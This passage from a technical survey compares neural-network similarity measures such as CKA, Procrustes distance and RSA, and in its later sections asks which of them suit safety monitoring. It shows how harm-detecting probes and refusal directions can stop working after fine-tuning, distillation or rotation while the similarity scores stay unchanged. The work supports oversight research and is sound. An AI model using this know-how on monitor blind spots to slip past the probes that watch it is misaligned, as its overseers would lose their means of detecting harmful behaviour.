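These results support the paper's argument more strongly for the size of a difference than for rankings. Among the 16 representations other than controls, rankings based on two random sets of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84, while RSA and Procrustes rankings on English correlated at 0.64, so changing the measure affected rankings more than changing the vowels. With five vowels, the correlation between random sets fell to 0.31. The choice of categories therefore affects rankings more than the choice of measure does, but only when there are few categories. The experiment on which vowels to include also used only English,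 and each row of the matrix averaged many recordings. Where each row is a single image or sentence, researchers don't have to choose how to group the inputs, but they still have to choose which ones to include.

### Sampling requirements for a reported score

The ecologists' two sampling requirements, on small and on unequal samples, carry over to networks, although the second then concerns unequal numbers of units. Both rule out uncorrected CKA unless the inputs far outnumber the effective dimensions. A reported score should meet five conditions:

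- **Known chance level.** The researcher should report the score for randomly paired inputs, or use a measure such as debiased CKA for which it averages zero. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, every shuffle must repeat the search, and comparisons between models should also include scores at fixed layers.
- **Enough inputs.** The score should be about the same on a random half of the inputs. For neighbour overlap, the number of neighbours must halve too.
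- **An error range.** This should come from resampling whatever the researcher sampled: always the inputs, and also the units if the recording covers only some of them.
- **A stated selection rule.** Readers need to know where the inputs came from, which ones the researcher discarded, how any categories were formed and how the activations were prepared.
- **A second set of inputs.** The conclusion should hold on another set that would have been just as reasonable. If it concerns a particular distinction, such as the one between cats and dogs, at least one set should vary little else, so that stronger features don't hide a disagreement.

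## Does a high score show that two models compute the same thing?

A researcher can meet all five sampling conditions, find a CKA of 0.95 between two models, and still not know whether the models do the same thing with their inputs. The ecologists' requirements don't settle this either, because they concern the formula rather than the models. Some researchers therefore test measures on representations whose differences they already know from other evidence, and check whether the scores reflect those differences.

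### Deleting components and changing seeds

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) began this line of work with *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They wanted a measure that responds to changes that affect what a model can do (sensitivity) and ignores changes that don't (specificity). They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions that account for more of a layer's activations.

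One test of specificity used copies of the language model BERT trained from different random starting weights (seeds). Such copies behave much alike, so layer 7 of one copy should be closer to layer 7 of another than to distant layers of its own network. This held under CKA, but under PWCCA, layer 7 was closer to every other layer of its own network than to layer 7 of the other copy.

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those that explained the least variance, and trained a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They called a change detectable once the measured distance between the original and altered layers exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained with different seeds. Before any deletion, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

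| Measure | Components deleted before the change is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA fails because it weights each component by the square of its variance, λ. When a deletion leaves the other components unchanged, the CKA between the original layer and the reduced one is the square root of the share of Σλ² that remains. Procrustes similarity is the square root of the remaining share of Σλ. BERT's last layer has 768 dimensions, so deleting 97% of its components leaves 23. If the variances fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeping the 23 largest components would give a CKA of 0.99 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.72.

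Both tests rest on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues replaced them with a general procedure. They take a set of representations, measure some ability f of each, such as probe accuracy, and choose the best one, A, as the reference. For every other representation B, they compute the difference in ability, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the distance d(A, B) under the similarity measure being tested. They evaluate the measure by the rank correlation between these differences and distances.

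| What varies | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Seed of fine-tuning | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning | Accuracy on numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

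The third row shows where the intuition behind the specificity test goes wrong. It covers 100 models fine-tuned from the same copy of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs that share words without one sentence following from the other. All three measures partly predicted this accuracy using only activations on ordinary sentences. So some of the sensitivity to seeds that had looked like a fault reflected real differences between the models. Every measure did badly in the last two rows, which Ding and colleagues offered as a challenge for future measures.

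A difference in accuracy is also a crude standard. Two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly can disagree on up to 40% of them, yet they count as identical in function under this procedure.

### Six kinds of ground truth

The ReSi benchmark goes further in both directions, with finer comparisons of behaviour and with differences that the researchers built in themselves. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, applied 24 measures to 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Their six tests ask whether a measure's scores follow:

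- differences in accuracy between models that differ only in their seed
- differences between the same models' individual outputs
- how many of the training labels were random
- how reliably an artificial clue in the training data gave away the right label
- how heavily the training inputs had been altered to make the model robust
- the distance between layers of one network

In the tests on labels, clues and alterations, two models trained in the same way should score as more similar than two trained differently.

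No measure ranked first in every domain. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was a variant of neighbour overlap that divides by the number of distinct neighbours, and researchers had rarely used it for this purpose. Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half.

The table below gives results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, a small image network. The rows on accuracy, outputs and layers give rank correlations. The other rows show how well the scores separate the groups, where 1 means perfect separation.

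| Test | CKA, BERT | Procrustes, BERT | Neighbours, BERT | CKA, ResNet18 | Procrustes, ResNet18 | Neighbours, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Clues | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
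| Layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

These results depend at least as much on the network as on the measure. All three measures perfectly separated the image networks that had learned to rely on different clues, but none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on the same test with BERT. The accuracy row is also noisy because ten models give only 45 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, chance alone would often produce correlations of 0.2 or more in either direction.

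Scaling the activations to unit norm, which removes differences in total magnitude, also made a large difference, but whether it helped depended on the test and the network. Without scaling, Procrustes distance separated the BERT models trained on random labels much better (0.86 instead of 0.49), but its correlation with the outputs of one graph network fell from 0.63 to −0.18.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns. Two models trained on different clues might still have similar representations, and their test would then penalize a measure for correctly rating the models as similar.

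### Combining several layers

All of these scores compare one layer with another. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandaita and Gerken (2026) combine several layers of each network before comparing the networks. They rescale each layer's centred kernel matrix and add a constant, so that no entry is negative and every row sums to 1. Each row then gives the step probabilities from one input in a random walk over the inputs. The product of several layers' matrices describes a walk that takes one step in each layer, and a form of CKA compares the two networks' products. A related measure starts from tables of distances instead of kernel matrices.

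They also try a simpler version that takes t steps within a single layer. Centring removes the added constant again, so this version compares the t-th powers of the two centred kernel matrices. For models with the same patterns, it equals the earlier formula, which gives Procrustes similarity at t = ½ and CKA at t = 1, with t set to 2 or more. Weak features therefore count even less than under CKA.

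Combining layers helped most with language models. For differences in accuracy between BERT models, the correlation was 0.43, compared with −0.06 for CKA and 0.35 for the best of the 24 older measures. For the outputs of SmolLM2, a larger language model, it was 0.74, compared with 0.57. On Ding and colleagues' challenge set, it rose from 0.24 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. (The paper labels these as Kendall correlations, but its figures for the older measures match the original Spearman ones.)

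The new measures aren't always better either. For BERT's outputs, the best of them reached 0.41, while an older neighbour-based measure reached 0.56, and results on graphs were mixed. The best layers to combine also varied, with layers from across the network working best in the accuracy test and only the deepest layers in the output test. Someone without ground truth would not know which to choose.

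### Telling model families apart

Another possible ground truth is how the models were built. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a measure separates 35 image models into six families, defined by architecture and by whether the models learned from labelled images. The main statistic is d′, the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Values above 2 usually count as strong separation.

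RSA scored 3.95, soft matching 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and linear regression 2.02. A follow-up, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), added linear CKA at 3.91, PWCCA at 1.55 and SVCCA at 1.02. Measures invariant to all or most linear maps separated the families least well. The ranking was similar for telling apart regions of the visual cortex in brain scans of four people.

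Wu and colleagues caution that the criterion comes from human intuition, and that models from different families may have converged. In their follow-up, they combined the scores of all the measures and grouped the models by the result. The self-supervised models, which learn without labels, mostly grouped together across architectures. If that resemblance reflects real convergence, a measure shouldn't be rated higher for separating those architectures.

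The fused score had by far the highest d′, at 12.42. But the fusion adjusts each pair's score according to the other models in the collection, so adding or removing a third model can change how similar two models appear. The chi-square distance used in ecology has the same weakness.

A more basic problem is that models are grouped into families by how they were made, not by what they compute. If a convolutional network and a transformer extract the same information from photographs, linear regression's low d′ may be correct. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the low d′ reflects such convergence or a weakness of the measure.

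### Agreement between linear readouts

There is also a theoretical link between similarity scores and function, through what a later layer could read from the activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* derives it as follows. Let z be a target, a list with one number for each of the n inputs. A linear readout of X has weights w and produces the outputs Xw. Choose the weights that maximise

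zᵀXw/n − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second penalises large weights. The solution is w = Xᵀz/(nb), so the readout's outputs are proportional to XXᵀz = Kz. The best readout of the other model likewise gives outputs proportional to Lz. The agreement between the two readouts is the inner product of Kz and Lz, which is zᵀKLz.

If a target's values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the average of zᵀKLz over many targets is the trace of KL, which equals ⟨K, L⟩. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two models' average agreements with themselves gives linear CKA. If the penalty applies to the size of the readout's outputs instead of its weights, and both models have the same width, the same steps give the average squared canonical correlation.

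The assumption about the targets is strong. It means that we can't predict the target's value for one photograph of a cat from its value for another, but real tasks give related inputs related answers. So CKA averages over arbitrary labellings, and the tasks people care about are a tiny and unusual part of these.

This average can be high even when two models don't agree at all on a particular task. In the earlier example of four animals and four vehicles, both models had a strong feature that separated animals from vehicles, and their CKA was 0.997. But if the task is to separate cats and dogs from hawks and owls, the first model's readout is proportional to the right answer, while the second model's readout is zero for all eight inputs.

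A user who knows which tasks matter can average over those instead, by replacing the trace of KL with the trace of K·C·L, where C is the covariance matrix of the targets' values. A cautious user can compute the lowest agreement over all targets of length 1, which is the smallest eigenvalue of (KL + LK)/2. In the animal example, the lowest agreement is 0 and the highest is 5,184.

With suitable scaling, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that two models' readouts are close on average, but they can also be close when the distance is large. For example, if two models have 1,000 equally strong patterns each and none in common, their Procrustes distance is as large as it can be. But if each kernel matrix is scaled so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, the average squared difference between the readouts is 0.002 out of a possible 2, because neither readout recovers much of an arbitrary target.

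The stricter definition in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* requires two representations to carry equal information about the input. This removes the need to choose tasks, because neither representation then has an advantage for any property that can be computed from the input. But any two layers that give every input its own activations meet this requirement, however hard that information is to extract, so in its strict form the definition rarely distinguishes two models.

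### High scores without the task

The readout result concerns averages over tasks. Cloos and colleagues examined particular tasks in the experiment that adjusts random noise until it resembles recordings from monkey brains. Because the noise starts with no structure, any structure it has at a given score was needed to reach that score.

For each measure, they recorded the score at which a decoder had closed 90% of the gap between chance and its accuracy on the real recordings. In one data set, where monkeys judged moving coloured dots, this score ranged from below 0.5 for some measures to almost 1 for others. It also varied between data sets. For an angular version of Procrustes similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, it was about 0.5 in this data set but more than 0.8 in a very similar experiment on another brain region. In the second experiment, the score for ordinary linear regression could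 come close to 1 without the decoder ever matching its accuracy on the real data, which is the same problem described earlier for CKA.

Nobody can therefore name a score that is good in general. The measures do partly constrain one another. When Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once on one data set, a high Procrustes score forced CKA to be high, but a high CKA left a wide range of Procrustes scores possible.

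These results prove that a representation can score high without containing the task information, but they don't show that this is common. Gradient-based optimisation of noise reaches a high score in the easiest way available, and a network trained on the task may reach the same score in a different way.

### The same function from different representations

A network can also keep its function while its representation changes almost completely. Suppose a network's hidden layer has one unit, with the activations of Z from the four-input example (2, 2, −2, −2), and the network outputs that unit's activation. Adding a second unit with activations 20, −20, 20 and −20 and an outgoing weight of zero leaves every output unchanged, but the CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 0.01. If we instead reverse the sign of the original unit's outgoing weight, every output changes sign, but the CKA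 is 1 because the hidden layer is the same.

For networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive all the weight settings that solve a given task equally well in *Not all solutions are created equal*. The hidden layer can use almost any invertible recoding of the information the task needs, and can also carry irrelevant information that the outgoing weights cancel. In one perfect solution, the hidden activations for a set of items form a picture of an elephant.

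They then moved networks at random among perfect solutions and compared them. Linear regression scores were only slightly higher between networks with the same function than between those with different functions. The scores depended most on whether the hidden layers carried irrelevant information. RSA scores involving such layers fluctuated unpredictably, and a decoder fitted at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs never changed.

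Some solutions don't have this freedom. The training data fully determine the hidden layer's kernel matrix if the hidden activations and the outgoing weights are together as small as possible, or if both layers of weights are. However, these two kinds of solution have different kernel matrices, so a network of one kind doesn't perfectly match a network of the other even when both compute the same function.

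Small activations make a network robust to noise in its weights. With suitably scaled noise and P training examples, the expected error is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)/2P

where W₁X stands for the hidden activations, W₂ for the outgoing weights, and c doesn't depend on the choice of solution. In the example with the extra unit, an error of 0.1 in its outgoing weight would shift each output by 2, as much as the real signal. The same error in the first unit's weight would shift it by only 0.2. Robustness to noise in the inputs gives no such guarantee, and neither does good performance on new data.

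The hidden activations of a nonlinear network can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set.

Ordinary training would not produce the elephants, and the analysis deliberately ignores how a network finds its solution. Training often favours small weights, for example through the weight decay that made separately trained autoencoders agree, so similarity scores may follow function fairly well among ordinary trained networks. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) provide some evidence in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*. They trained a network to predict similarity scores from other networks' weights,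 then used its predictions to choose where to join the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. The predictions identified useful connections, although the network had not been trained on the results of such joins. But this relationship between similarity and function depends on how people train networks, and it need not hold for a network that someone has deliberately altered.

### Weighing tests against requirements

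A functional test needs a ground truth that researchers trust, and several of the ground truths above are doubtful. Ding and colleagues revised their intuition about seeds once they had better data, and the family test may give a measure a lower score for detecting real convergence. A good result may also not extend beyond the models in the test. CKA, for example, ranked first for language models but eleventh for graph models.

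A mathematical requirement applies to every pair of representations, including pairs that no benchmark contains, but we still need a reason why the property matters. For example, the arccosine of CKA satisfies the triangle inequality, but it ranks pairs exactly as CKA does, so it would be just as insensitive to deleted components. Because the rankings are identical, tests based on ranks can't show whether a measure is a metric, even though being a metric matters a great deal to someone adding up changes over many updates.

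The two approaches work best together. The deletion experiment showed that weak components can carry information a probe needs, which is a reason to care how much weight they get. The formula for CKA explains the failure and predicts it for untested layers. In ecology, Barwell and colleagues combined the two approaches when they altered artificial communities by known amounts. They knew exactly what had changed, but their list of properties determined which changes they tried.

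Ding and colleagues argue that comparing models directly on a small set of abilities, instead of using a similarity measure, may miss important differences, since models with similar accuracy on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data. This is a good reason to want a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks. It also limits what a benchmark can establish, because there is no ground truth for differences that nobody has thought to test for.

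## Which invariances suit which safety uses?

People who monitor a model usually know of at least one tool that depends on its activations, such as a probe that flags harmful requests or a steering direction that the developer adds to the activations to make the model refuse more often. They can choose a similarity measure based on that tool. The measure should ignore changes to the representation that don't affect how the tool works, and detect all others.

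### A probe that stops working

Suppose we add a third unit, which outputs 0 for every input, to the rectangle X from the four-input example. Suppose also that a and c are harmful requests, while b and d are harmless. The second unit is +1 for the harmful requests and −1 for the harmless ones, so a probe that reads only that unit and flags every score above 0 classifies all four correctly.

Now suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by −3 along the probe's direction. The harmful requests move to −2 and the harmless ones to −4, so the old probe flags nothing. Linear CKA between the old and new activations is still 1, and the centred Procrustes distance is still 0, because centring removes a shift that is the same for every input. A refitted probe would put its threshold at −3 and make no mistakes.

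Suppose instead that the update rotates the activations by 90° in the plane of the first two units. The second unit is now 2 for a and b and −2 for c and d. The old probe flags a and b, one harmful request and one harmless one, so it does no better than guessing. CKA and Procrustes distance again show no change, and a refitted probe again classifies every request correctly.

Raw Euclidean distance, without centring or alignment, detects both updates, but it can also be large when an update has no effect on the probe or the model's output. Suppose an update adds 10 to the third unit for every input, and neither the probe nor any later layer uses that unit. Both outputs stay the same, yet every activation vector moves more than three times as far as in the shift that disabled the probe.

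The last row of the table is the update from earlier that flattened the rectangle into the line Z.

| Update | Distance each input moves | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Average CCA | Typical change in probe score | Harmful requests the old probe flags | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of −3 along the probe | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 of 2 | perfect |
| Rotation by 90° | 3.16 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.24 | 1 of 2 | perfect |
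| Shift of 10 in the unused unit | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 | perfect |
| Collapse onto the line | 1 | 0.970 | 0.460 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 2 | guessing |

Only the collapse destroys the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, yet it moves the activations least.

For someone who wants to keep the old probe, the relevant measure is how much the probe's scores change. If w is the vector of the probe's weights, and X and X′ are the old and new activations on the same n inputs, the root-mean-square change is ‖(X′ − X)w‖/√n, without centring. This measure ignores only movement perpendicular to w. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) extends this idea to a set of probes. The directions perpendicular to all their weights form the "probe-invisible subspace". Treating activations that differ only along those directions as equal gives the "probe-visible quotient".

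### Old probes on updated models

Even for a single probe, we have to decide whether only the order of the scores matters or also their values. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The shift of −3 leaves AUC at 1 because it doesn't change the order of the scores. AUC is therefore a suitable measure for someone who reviews the highest-scoring requests each day, but not for an automatic filter with a fixed threshold.

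Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the other the developer's chat model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words.

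If rotation alone had weakened the probes, those for the distilled models would have kept 82 to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts (the cosine of the angle), but they kept 88 to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probes' weights. The four-input example shows why the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Rotating the probe's direction towards the silent third unit only shrinks the scores, so the probe still classifies every input correctly at any angle below 90°. Rotating it towards the first unit, where the inputs vary strongly, causes errors once the angle reaches about 27°.

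The fixed threshold worked less well. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models, and 38 to 68% on the distilled models. AUC on that set changed by at most 0.042 for the distilled models. A general upward shift of the scores would produce this pattern.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that probes were more fragile. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54% of the probes tested lost at least 0.05 of AUC, compared with 1 to 3% after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely. The loss depended on what the probe detected, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost that much, compared with 8% of those trained on XSTest, the data Tsatsos used.

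The information had mostly survived. In the 42 cases where Duan trained a new probe, that probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also kept the old probe and used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 stale cases tested, although a case counted as repaired once it regained half the loss or reached an AUC of 0.70. Because the main score was AUC, a uniform shift like the one in the example would not have counted as damage.

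### Shared coordinates

The usual reason for ignoring rotation is that the units of separately trained networks don't correspond. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) gives an example with two vision transformers of equal width, pretrained on different image collections. They organise images similarly according to CKA, but their activations match coordinate by coordinate only after a Procrustes alignment.

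Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so each column of the representation matrix comes from the same unit before and after. Subtracting one matrix from the other is therefore meaningful, and the usual reason for ignoring rotation no longer applies. The argument that the next layer can compensate for a rotation also fails, because a probe trained before fine-tuning keeps its old weights. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) likewise treats sensitivity to rotation as an advantage in a measure of drift.

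A distilled model can share coordinates with its base model but not with its teacher. The DeepSeek successors that Tsatsos tested began as copies of their base models, and the cosine between a prompt's activations in the base model and in its successor was still 0.79 to 0.96. They have no such relation to the teacher whose outputs they learned from.

Developers can also remove shared coordinates on purpose by applying a rotation Q to the activations between a transformer's blocks. The first weights in each block can undo the rotation and the last can restore it, so the model's answers stay exactly the same. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to run language models with 4-bit numbers. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some models subtract the average over all units between blocks, and that an arbitrary rotation before this step can give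 a different result from the same rotation after it.

A probe on a model rotated in this way needs the weights Qᵀw instead of w. With w, the probe can fail as in the example, even though the model behaves exactly as before.

### Requirements for each use

| Use | Changes to ignore | Changes to register | Reason | Measures that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an old probe | Movement perpendicular to its weights | Any shift, rotation or rescaling that alters its scores | Weights and threshold are fixed | Change in the old probe's scores, or the share of decisions that change |
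| Keeping a steering direction | Movement that doesn't alter the effect of steering | Rotation of the direction the model uses, and changes in how later layers respond | Later layers read the direction | Cosine between the old direction and a newly estimated one, together with a test of behaviour |
| Refitting a probe | Shifts and invertible linear maps | Loss of the distinction | New weights and a new threshold can compensate | Accuracy of the refitted probe; for many properties at once, regression with the old model as target |
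| Moving a probe to another model | Differences in coordinates, and features the probe doesn't read | Failure to recover the probe's scores | The user can fit a map between the models | Regression with the old probe's scores as target; Procrustes if the map must be a rotation |
| Checking that a distilled model kept a concept | Invertible linear maps of the student, and features it has added | Loss of the concept, however little variance it had | Only the teacher's concept matters | Accuracy of a new probe on the student, or regression with the teacher's probe scores as target |
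| Comparing models across a family | Permutation, rotation, shifts and overall scale | Differences in how the models arrange the inputs | Units don't correspond, and clustering needs a distance | Angular Procrustes distance or the arccosine of CKA |

**Steering.** Comparing activations alone can't establish that a steering direction still works, because its effect depends on later layers. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on benign instructions from the average on malicious ones, and track its cosine similarity with the original direction during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes between harmful prompts moving away from a fixed set of refusal directions and the directions themselves rotating, two changes that a single number would combine. *Preserving Safety During Sequential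 Fine-Tuning* (2026) also tests behaviour by removing the refusal direction from the activations and recording how far the refusal rate falls. If it barely falls, refusal no longer depends much on that direction, regardless of its cosine similarity with the original one.

A measure should register some changes that the developer shouldn't prevent. Du and colleagues added a fine-tuning penalty for changes in how far each training example's activations extend along the original refusal direction. A weight of 0.1 or 0.2 typically reduced these changes and the safety risk without harming performance on the task being learned. A weight of 1 or 2 reduced the risk further but also lowered task performance, so learning the task apparently required some of this change.

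The table assumes that a refitted probe can use any weights. If the probe is trained on few labelled examples or with a penalty on large weights, the measure should also reflect how much the distinction has shrunk.

**Moving a probe.** *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes measuring how similar two systems are from bringing their representations into a shared space. Moving a probe between models requires the second, so CKA is of little use because it gives a score but no map. Lee and Kondor moved probes from a Qwen model to a Mistral model by running the same unlabelled texts through both and fitting a map between the parts of the representations that the probes use. AUC on Mistral ranged from 0.67 for jailbreak attempts to 0.97 for sentiment, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 on Qwen. The map also depends on the texts used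 to fit it. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) notes that a Procrustes fit is well determined only for directions in which the calibration activations vary, so moving a jailbreak probe requires calibration texts whose activations vary along the probe's direction.

**Distillation.** Average CCA was low for the student that imitated its teacher's class probabilities but lost the birds' attributes. The average could show this loss because those representations had only ten dimensions. Losing one dimension of ten lowers the average by up to 0.1, but losing one of 4,096 lowers it by about 0.0002. If the student is narrower than the teacher, the average may not fall at all, as with the line and the rectangle. A probe fitted to the student avoids both problems. Without labels, the student's probe can be fitted to the teacher's probe scores.

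The difference between two models' outputs can also bound the error of a linear probe. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if a linear probe on the teacher gives a concept's probabilities exactly, the best linear probe on the student has an error of at most a constant times the squared logit distance between the models. The constant depends on how the concept's weights relate to the teacher's unembeddings.

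Two safety uses can require opposite invariances for the same pair of models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines whether one model derives from another. Someone who copies a model can rotate its representations without changing any output, so a test for derivation must be invariant to rotation. But a probe trained on the original can fail on the rotated copy, so anyone reusing that probe needs a measure that is sensitive to rotation.

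### Directions nobody thought to monitor

One objection to building a measure from existing probes is that no one knows in advance which directions matter. A model could acquire a new harmful tendency along a direction that none of the probes detects, and the measure would miss it.

Lee and Kondor's results show how large this gap can be. In their study, eight probes, for toxicity, sentiment and six kinds of harm, together covered only 1.4% of the direction of a ninth probe, for privacy violations. When they moved the privacy probe to other models using only the part of the activations in the space spanned by the eight probes, its AUC was about 0.68, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 using the whole activations. Lee and Kondor prefer the restricted map because users can tell from it when existing probes don't cover a concept. But the comparison also shows that most of what the privacy probe relies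 on lies outside the space the other eight span.

One reply is to use several measures with different invariances. We can arrange them so that each removes one more kind of change. Start with the raw squared distance between old and new activations, then remove the average shift, then the best rotation, and finally the best linear map from the new activations to the old. For the four updates in the example, the squared distance per input is:

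| Update | Raw | After removing the average shift | After the best rotation | After the best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of −3 along the probe | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation by 90° | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift of 10 in the unused unit | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse onto the line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first column in which the distance is zero identifies the kind of change. If the distance is positive in every column, some information can no longer be recovered by any linear readout of the new activations. This comparison doesn't require a list of important directions. In real updates all four distances will usually be positive, and the drop from one column to the next shows how much of the movement each kind of change explains.

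The reply only partly answers the objection. The shift that disabled the probe and the shift that affected nothing have the same pattern, and the harmless shift is larger. Combining invariances shows what kind of change occurred but not whether it matters, so someone still has to check whether anything uses the direction that shifted.

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can sometimes reveal what the fine-tuning was for, even without a list of things to look for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) on 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as giving risky financial advice or believing false facts about baking. They ran thousands of unrelated texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the differences in activations at the first few tokens.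 They then translated the average difference into related words, and also added it to the model's activations to see what the model wrote. An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it was allowed ten times as many queries.

Centring removes this average difference, so CKA and centred Procrustes distance would discard it. The method also depends on shared coordinates, because it subtracts one model's activations from the other's.

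To check whether the shift mattered, Minder and colleagues restored the original model's values along that direction only. All three models they tested then made worse predictions on the fine-tuning data, so later layers were using the shift. Two of the three made better predictions on ordinary text.

The method works best on the easiest cases. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, and the kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

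## How well do existing measures detect drift?

To detect drift, a developer needs a measure and a threshold. If an update's score exceeds the threshold, someone investigates. A good detector flags every damaging update and no others. Raju compared several measures for this purpose and recommended one named Shesha over both CKA and Procrustes distance.

### What Shesha measures

In its original form, Shesha describes a single model. It splits a layer's units at random into two halves and, for each half, computes a table of cosine distances between inputs (1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations). Its value is the Spearman correlation between the two tables, averaged over 30 random splits. A high value means that the two halves arrange the inputs similarly. Rotating the activations can change this value because it changes what each half contains.

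The drift experiments define drift differently, as 1 minus the Spearman correlation between the old and new models' tables, each computed from all the units. This is a form of RSA. Rotation doesn't change lengths or angles, so it doesn't change either table. In the previous section's example, a shift and a rotation each disabled the probe. This drift is 0.26 for the shift, because angles depend on the origin, but 0 for the rotation.

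Neither Shesha nor CKA is sensitive to rotation, so Raju is wrong to attribute Shesha's advantage over CKA to such sensitivity. The two measures are closely related. Raju scales each prompt's activations to length 1, so the cosine distance between two prompts' activations is half their squared Euclidean distance. By Williams's equivalence, linear CKA compares the same tables of squared distances. CKA centres the tables and gives the largest differences the most weight, whereas Shesha keeps only the order of the distances.

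### Twice as much drift?

The first experiment covers 23 pairs of language models from 11 families. Nearly every pair consists of a base model and the version its developer trained to follow instructions. The experiment ran each model on four sets of 50 prompts. Mean drift was 25.1% under Shesha and 12.9% under CKA, and Raju concludes that Shesha detects nearly twice as much change.

These percentages have no common unit. A drift of 12.9% means a CKA of 0.871, and the arccosine of 0.871 is 29.4°, or 33% of a right angle. If Raju had reported CKA as an angle, it would have shown more drift than Shesha, even though the ranking of pairs would be the same. Legendre and De Cáceres required an upper bound so that ecologists could compare values, and Barwell and colleagues rescaled every metric to a maximum of 1, but this fixes only the ends of each scale. The Gini-Simpson index, for example, barely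 fell when half the species were lost.

We can get a common unit by asking how much of some standard disturbance would produce the same score. In another experiment, Raju added random noise of known strength to 16 language models and averaged each measure's response. Interpolating between those averages gives a rough conversion:

| Measure | Mean drift over the 23 pairs | Noise level with the same drift |
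|---|---|---|
| Shesha | 25.1% | 0.16 |
| CKA | 12.9% | 0.14 |
| Procrustes | 15.0% | 0.11 |

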